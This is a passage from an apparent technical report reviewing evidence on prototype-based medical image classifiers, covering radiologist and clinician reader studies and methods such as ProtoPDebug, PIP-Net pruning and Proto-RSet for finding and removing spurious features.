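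The evidence is limited. Each of the six radiologists judged only six wrong ratings per display, for a total of 36 judgements per display. Each display also used different nodules, so one set may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single slice without the patient's history, while in practice they scroll through the whole scan and adjust the contrast. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less confident and easier to influence.

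The finding also changed how researchers described the model. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced Proto-Caps, cites example images to support the claim that the model's prototypes can help detect false classifications. *Proto-Caps*, a paper written after the test with radiologists, calls the explanations "persuasive" and acknowledges that they tend to make an incorrect diagnosis more likely when the model is wrong. Four of the six radiologists nevertheless said that the prototypes made their work easier.

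Mixed results like these are common in medicine. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features improved accuracy or made the model easier to interpret, but in 22, some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. Some studies reported both benefits and harms.

### Whether specialists recognise the evidence

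In other studies, specialists rated the explanations themselves. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from cancerous lesions in breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. Two radiologists rated ten prototypes and 22 matches between an image and a prototype. They also rated their trust in 22 classifications after seeing the five strongest prototypes for each. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and Berti and colleagues treated 3 or more as acceptable.

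| | Radiologist 1, rated 3 or more | Radiologist 2, rated 3 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Matches | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The malignant prototypes did worst, although they matter most for finding cancer. The low trust may have been appropriate, since the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancerous and on benign lesions) was only 70%. Checking this would require comparing trust in right and wrong classifications, which Berti and colleagues do not report. The model also learned from very little data, as the whole data set contained only 200 scans from 101 patients.

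One of the radiologists said that parts of the explanations were inconsistent with the signs radiologists learn to look for, but added that the computer probably reads a different greyscale. Like the sonographer who supposed that the algorithm could analyse an area the eye cannot, the radiologist noticed that the evidence made no sense to them and then suggested why it might be sound anyway. Both may have been right, since a network can use patterns that people don't see. But a reviewer who excuses every odd match can no longer use the explanation to detect errors.

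Specialists also disagree about which kind of explanation they want. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five gastroenterologists gave their impressions of several formats. Three liked a display that relates prototypes to concepts, one disliked it, and one, who preferred to have no explanations, considered it useful only for developing the model. In this report's terms, that last doctor saw a use for prototypes in auditing but not in reviewing.

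More favourable results come from breast ultrasound. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, selected prototypes from cases with biopsy results and left out those that radiologists had graded as borderline. Their reader study included nine radiologists and 120 lesions, half of them malignant. With the system's help, junior radiologists tended to do better, while senior radiologists became more confident. However, the system supplied its estimate of the cancer risk together with scores for how much the prototypes contributed, so the estimate alone could explain an improvement over unaided reading. In the fetal-age study, most of the improvement came from the estimate.

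### Examples from a system that was always right

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared examples with other displays in a much larger group. The 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed strep throat from photographs and descriptions of symptoms. For the first four cases, they had the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the likelihood of infection. For the next four, they had an AI diagnosis with one of three randomly assigned displays: the system's overall accuracy figures, the contribution of each visible sign, or example photographs. The example display showed two similar cases with the predicted diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

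| Display with the AI diagnosis | Infected patients identified | Uninfected patients identified | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| Contribution of each sign | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| Examples | 62% | 90% | 76% |

With the Centor score, participants had identified only 10% of infected patients and 75% of uninfected ones. The 10% figure is partly due to the score's format, which gave even infected patients a likelihood of only 11% to 17%. For uninfected patients, examples did significantly better than the contributions of signs, but the three displays were about equally good for infected patients.

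Gomez and colleagues wrote the diagnoses and picked the similar photographs by hand instead of using a working AI, and every diagnosis was correct. Agreeing with the system was therefore the same as being right, which is why the last column equals the average of the two before it. A display that only persuaded people would have scored as well as one that helped them judge. The study shows that clinicians agree more readily when they see examples than when they see the contributions of signs, but not whether they would notice a mistake. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the study with some wrong diagnoses.

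Agreeing with the system also did not mean that participants understood it or were ready to act on its advice. They rated their understanding lower with examples than with the Centor score (4.8 against 5.2 out of 7). With examples, they also recommended a confirmatory test for 40% of uninfected patients, compared with 30% with the Centor score, although that difference was not significant.

### Searching for similar cases

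Some systems show clinicians similar past images with known diagnoses, much like a nearest-neighbour explanation, but often make no prediction of their own. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reports a test in which nine readers at a hospital in Zurich diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9% when they saw similar images.

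This is a large gain, but readers could have done even better by copying the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images, which was right 89% of the time. As in the fetal-age study, the gain could therefore come from simple deference. Cases in which most of the retrieved images had the wrong diagnosis are more revealing.

Retrieved images can also contradict the clinician. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, two readers diagnosed lung diseases without a search tool, with the option of using it, and with instructions to use it every time. They were highly confident in 50% of cases when the tool was optional, but in only 32% when it was either mandatory or unavailable. The study suggests that the mandatory searches sometimes returned images that conflicted with the reader's diagnosis. Losing confidence helps when the diagnosis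 is wrong but does harm otherwise, so evaluations need to compare confidence ratings with the correct diagnoses.

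## Using prototypes to find and correct a model's wrong reasons

In the clinical studies, people judged explanations one case at a time. An auditor can instead review all of a model's prototypes before anyone uses the model, so that each correction applies to every later case. The auditor lists the prototypes, marks those that depend on irrelevant features, removes or penalises them, and has the model retrained if necessary. Finally, the auditor tests the model on images where the misleading feature is absent or appears with the wrong class.

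Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, call the obvious repair, deleting a bad prototype, "very fragile" because the network can learn the same feature again with another prototype. Developers could prevent this by freezing the remaining prototypes and retraining only the last layer. But if the network relied mainly on a misleading feature, its accuracy then tends to be poor, because it may never have learned good prototypes for anything else.

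### What people label in ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli and colleagues' own method, ProtoPDebug, keeps all the prototypes and trains them to avoid what people have marked as wrong. For each prototype, a person sees the training images that match it best, usually five, with the matching region highlighted. If the region shows something irrelevant, such as a branch behind a bird, the person marks it. The software cuts out the box that contains 95% of the prototype's response, converts the cut-out into a vector and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The person can forbid a patch for all classes or only one, since snow may be a fair clue to a winter scene but not to a breed of dog. People can also mark especially good patches, which go on a second list.

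The labels then enter the training objective as two extra terms. The forgetting term takes, for each class, the highest similarity score between any of its prototypes and any patch forbidden for that class, and averages these scores over the classes:

forgetting penalty = average over classes of max score(prototype, forbidden patch)

Suppose a class has two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.001 and 1 from a forbidden patch. ProtoPNet's formula gives them similarity scores of 6.9 and 0.7, and ProtoPDebug uses the higher score as the class's penalty. Training can lower the penalty by moving the first prototype away from the patch. If the second prototype then moves close to the patch, its score becomes the higher one and the penalty rises again. The penalty therefore discourages any of the class's prototypes from returning to the patch, which deleting a prototype cannot do.

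The remembering term works in the opposite direction, so training tries to raise the lowest score between a class's prototypes and its approved patches. After each round, people inspect the prototypes again, and the process ends when they find nothing more to forbid.

The method depends on the heatmap being accurate. If it marks a branch when the prototype responds to the wing, the person will forbid the wrong patch.

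### Planted squares and natural backgrounds

In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species from CUB-200 and pasted a coloured square into every training photograph of three of them, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. All the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the test photographs, an ordinary ProtoPNet trained with the squares did much worse than one trained without them. ProtoPDebug closed this gap with one forbidden patch per square, though it sometimes learned a prototype of water, which had not been forbidden.

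A second experiment used backgrounds that occur naturally in CUB-200. Bontempelli and colleagues selected the 20 species for which the background misled the network most, then corrected the network on the five worst. In each round, ten laypeople judged whether the highlighted patches showed part of the bird or only the background, and a patch counted as misleading if 80% of them said background. The table shows the F1 scores before and after the corrections. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many birds of a species the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

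| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Most of the gain came from two species. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%, although this figure relies on the standard heatmap. Repeated rounds of correction were necessary because, after people had forbidden branches and sky, the network began using the sea as evidence for one species, and they had to forbid that too.

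Bontempelli and colleagues switched off projection in all these experiments because it pulled prototypes towards the misleading features and would have put the ordinary ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. The corrected prototypes were therefore not tied to real training patches. Developers who want projection would have to apply it after the correction, and the auditor would then have to inspect the prototypes again.

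### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on a network that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. Earlier researchers had shown that classifiers rely on irrelevant marks in the data they used. They trained the network on 250 positive and 7,390 negative X-rays and tested it on 597 positive and 1,147 negative X-rays from other collections. Members of the laboratory did the labelling and forbade only obviously faulty prototypes, such as those that matched elbows or the area outside the body.

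Over several rounds, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, but both figures are low. If the score is the average of the F1 for the two classes, as in the experiment with squares, a model that called every X-ray positive would score 0.26 on this test set, and a coin toss would score about 0.49. The correction apparently turned a useless model into one slightly better than guessing. Removing a wrong reason doesn't give the network a right one, and people without medical training could not tell it which parts of the lungs matter.

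### Marking pixels instead of prototypes

IAIA-BL, an earlier adaptation of ProtoPNet for classifying masses in mammograms, uses radiologists' knowledge more directly than a list of forbidden patches does. Radiologists mark the relevant area in individual training images, and the training objective penalises a prototype for responding to pixels outside that area. It also penalises prototypes of other classes for responding to the image at all.

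But each marking applies to only one image. In the experiment with coloured squares, Bontempelli and colleagues gave IAIA-BL one marked image per square, as much feedback as they gave ProtoPDebug. With that feedback, IAIA-BL did no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet. More markings helped, but even with every training image marked, it did worse than a network trained on images without the squares.

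The developers of the competing method made this comparison, and they found that IAIA-BL gave inconsistent results when they changed the strength of its penalty. Small squares at random positions also have little in common with mammograms, where the relevant mass is usually one compact area that a radiologist can outline. The result is good evidence that forbidding a patch takes less labelling than marking pixels when the same object recurs across images, but it is little evidence of how well IAIA-BL works on the task it was made for.

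### Switching off prototypes in PIP-Net

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) corrected a trained model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, without retraining it. In the data set, half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. They used existing outlines of the patches to find 43 prototypes that overlapped with them, then set those prototypes' weights to zero.

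They also pasted coloured patches into the photographs of malignant lesions, to see whether the model would now call them benign.

| Test photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered photographs | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, without patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |

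Before the correction, the model missed nine out of ten cancers when a patch was pasted into the image. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, and would have made the correction look slightly harmful, because the test score fell from 94.1% to 93.5%. The correction worked because PIP-Net had learned other useful prototypes for benign lesions. These were enough to classify benign lesions with a patch, even though the average number of prototypes in an explanation fell from 13.6 to 2.6.

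The same repair left a second model, which detects hip fractures, without an answer for many patients. Nauta and colleagues noticed that 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to a particular X-ray view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room when a patient cannot move, and such patients often have a broken hip. With those prototypes switched off, the model found no evidence for either class in about half of the X-rays with that view, and abstained. For these patients, it had apparently been recognising the view rather than the fracture. Abstaining is safer than answering for the wrong reason, but the hospital would still need a model that can read these X-rays. Nauta and colleagues suggest partly retraining the model after such a correction.

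This kind of repair requires a PIP-Net that already works, and both of these models had only two classes. When *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested PIP-Net on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, the trained model gave meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" and "support devices".

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Correcting a ProtoPNet by retraining can take days if a subject expert and a programmer have to take turns. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid this delay by computing many acceptable models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. The full set for ProtoPNets is far too large to compute, so their method, Proto-RSet, fixes the convolutional layers and the prototypes and varies only the weights of the last layer. It also lets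 each prototype count only towards its own class.

With everything else fixed, the training loss (the error that training minimises) has a single lowest point, at weights w*. Near that point, a quadratic formula approximates it:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction from the lowest-loss weights, w*. If a loss up to 10% above the minimum is acceptable, the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid around w*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, so the software checks whether the ellipsoid contains any point where that weight is zero. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.50, so the limit is 0.55. If the best model without the prototype has a loss of 0.53, the auditor can remove the prototype. If that model has a loss of 0.60, the software reports that every acceptable model uses the prototype.

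Donnelly and colleagues computed the set in less than 20 minutes for each of the 18 combinations of data set and network they tried, and each later removal took seconds. Accuracy held steady even when they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes.

They then asked people to correct a network trained on CUB-200 photographs, with coloured squares pasted into images of half the species. Participants removed 81 of its 1,509 prototypes on average. Proto-RSet took 2.1 minutes of computing, compared with 94 minutes for ProtoPDebug given the same feedback. Setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the others reduced accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, while Proto-RSet reduced it by 0.5.

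The guarantee is limited in audits because the method measures acceptable performance on the training data, which contain the misleading feature. In a model for skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the 21 prototypes either duplicated another or did not focus on the lesion. When they removed nine of these, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that the tenth could not be removed. When they removed it anyway along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

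Donnelly and colleagues present this warning as a benefit because it protects users from an unexpected loss of accuracy. But the same drop would occur if the model relied on something irrelevant that also appears in the test photographs. An auditor should treat a prototype that looks wrong and cannot be removed as a reason to investigate the data, and perhaps to reject the model.

### Removing a prototype and removing the dependence

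A model can lose a prototype and still depend on the feature it showed, most directly because another prototype shows the same feature. Donnelly and colleagues took the feedback of a participant who had found all 27 of the clearest square prototypes and looked for others that still focused mainly on squares. Seven remained after Proto-RSet, none of which the participant had marked, and 21 after ProtoPDebug. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProtoPDebug, which would normally show the remaining prototypes to the person in another round.

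Removing a prototype can also make the model depend more on another by increasing the other's weight. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. The second prototype looked quite different, but if it had carried the same feature, the removal would have achieved little. When they only penalized the unwanted prototypes while retraining the last layer, some of those prototypes kept part of their weight.

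A flawed prototype is hardest to detect when it looks sound. Each feature vector can depend on pixels far outside the highlighted region, so a prototype that appears to show a wing may also respond to a square in the corner. Proto-RSet and Bontempelli and colleagues both leave the convolutional layers unchanged, so the vectors can still encode the misleading feature after the correction. Only testing the whole model's predictions can show whether the feature still affects them.

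The choice of test images affects whether a model's reliance on a spurious feature can be detected. A model that has learned only the feature does badly on photographs without it, but a model that has also learned the real signs can do well on them. The skin-lesion model correctly classified 67% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 9% of those with one, so its dependence on the patch showed up only when the patch appeared with the wrong class.

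For their experiment with natural backgrounds, Bontempelli and colleagues also made test photographs by placing birds of one species on backgrounds from another, so that the misleading feature appears with the wrong class. They used these photographs to choose the species, and the F1 scores before and after correction probably come from them too. In the experiment with coloured squares, they tested only on photographs without squares. Donnelly and colleagues did the same, and their network's accuracy did not improve after the correction. They had deliberately chosen a network that did much worse on those photographs than on its training data, so removing the square prototypes evidently did not teach it the features of birds that it had failed to learn.

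Even the skin-lesion model may still depend somewhat on the patches. After the correction, pasting in a patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 69.3% to 65.7%, a difference of about 13 photographs. Some remaining prototypes may respond to the patches, or the pasted patches may hide part of the lesion. Pasting in a plain grey patch of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

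### Known and unknown faults

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the fault in advance and told people what to look for, but people still missed a lot. Donnelly and colleagues asked participants to find prototypes of brightly coloured squares. They rejected 20 of 51 submissions because the participants had found almost none or had removed too many prototypes from photographs without squares. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes. The average of 81 removals includes only the 31 people whose submissions were accepted.

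The hip X-rays are better evidence that an audit can reveal something new, because Nauta and colleagues found the emergency-room view by looking through the prototypes. A layperson who didn't know how the hospital works would have seen only hips and missed the fault. They found other problems in the same way. One prototype in an ankle model responded to casts and splints, which showed that the data included follow-up X-rays that should have been left out. Another, in a collection of bone X-rays, led them to an image labelled "normal" that contained metal. The off-lesion prototypes in Donnelly and colleagues' skin model were not planted either.

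These discoveries all concern things a person can see and name. An audit would miss the compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, which no prototype revealed. Audits also work poorly when a prototype mixes several things. Elhadri and colleagues point out that having people remove prototypes works only if each prototype has a clear meaning, and that many prototypes in medical applications are irrelevant to the task. If a prototype responds to both a bird's feet and the branch under them, removing it would correct the fault but also discard useful evidence. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues address this in *Personalized Interpretability* with YoursProtoP, a method that splits and adapts such prototypes according to a user's feedback.

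The discoveries also do not show how many faults the inspectors overlooked. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faults without telling them, mix in some sound models, and count both the faults found and the false alarms. None of the studies described here did so.

### How long an audit takes

ProtoPDebug's bird experiment required judgements on ten prototypes, two for each of five species, whereas an ordinary ProtoPNet for CUB-200 has 2,000. The table scales up the times from the experiments and adds an assumed minute per prototype for a specialist who has to think about each one.

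| Kind of inspection | Time per prototype | Time for 2,000 prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for one known, conspicuous fault (Donnelly and colleagues) | 1.3 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Judging five images at 6 seconds each (Bontempelli and colleagues) | 30 seconds | 17 hours |
| Specialist judgement (assumed) | 1 minute | 33 hours |

These times are for one person and one round. Two corrections and a final check, as in the bird experiment, would raise the 17 hours to 50, and using ten people, as Bontempelli and colleagues did, would raise that to 500. Ten people are probably more than necessary for telling birds from background, since the participants agreed 96% of the time. A second opinion seems worth the extra time for medical images, since the two radiologists in Berti and colleagues' study often rated the same prototypes differently.

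Models with fewer prototypes are much easier to review. Nauta and colleagues' four medical PIP-Nets used between 29 and 119 prototypes each, so reviewing one model would take 15 minutes to an hour at 30 seconds per prototype. Marking pixels, as IAIA-BL requires, takes time in proportion to the number of training images, not prototypes. At an assumed minute per image, marking the 7,640 chest X-rays in the COVID-19 experiment would take 127 hours.
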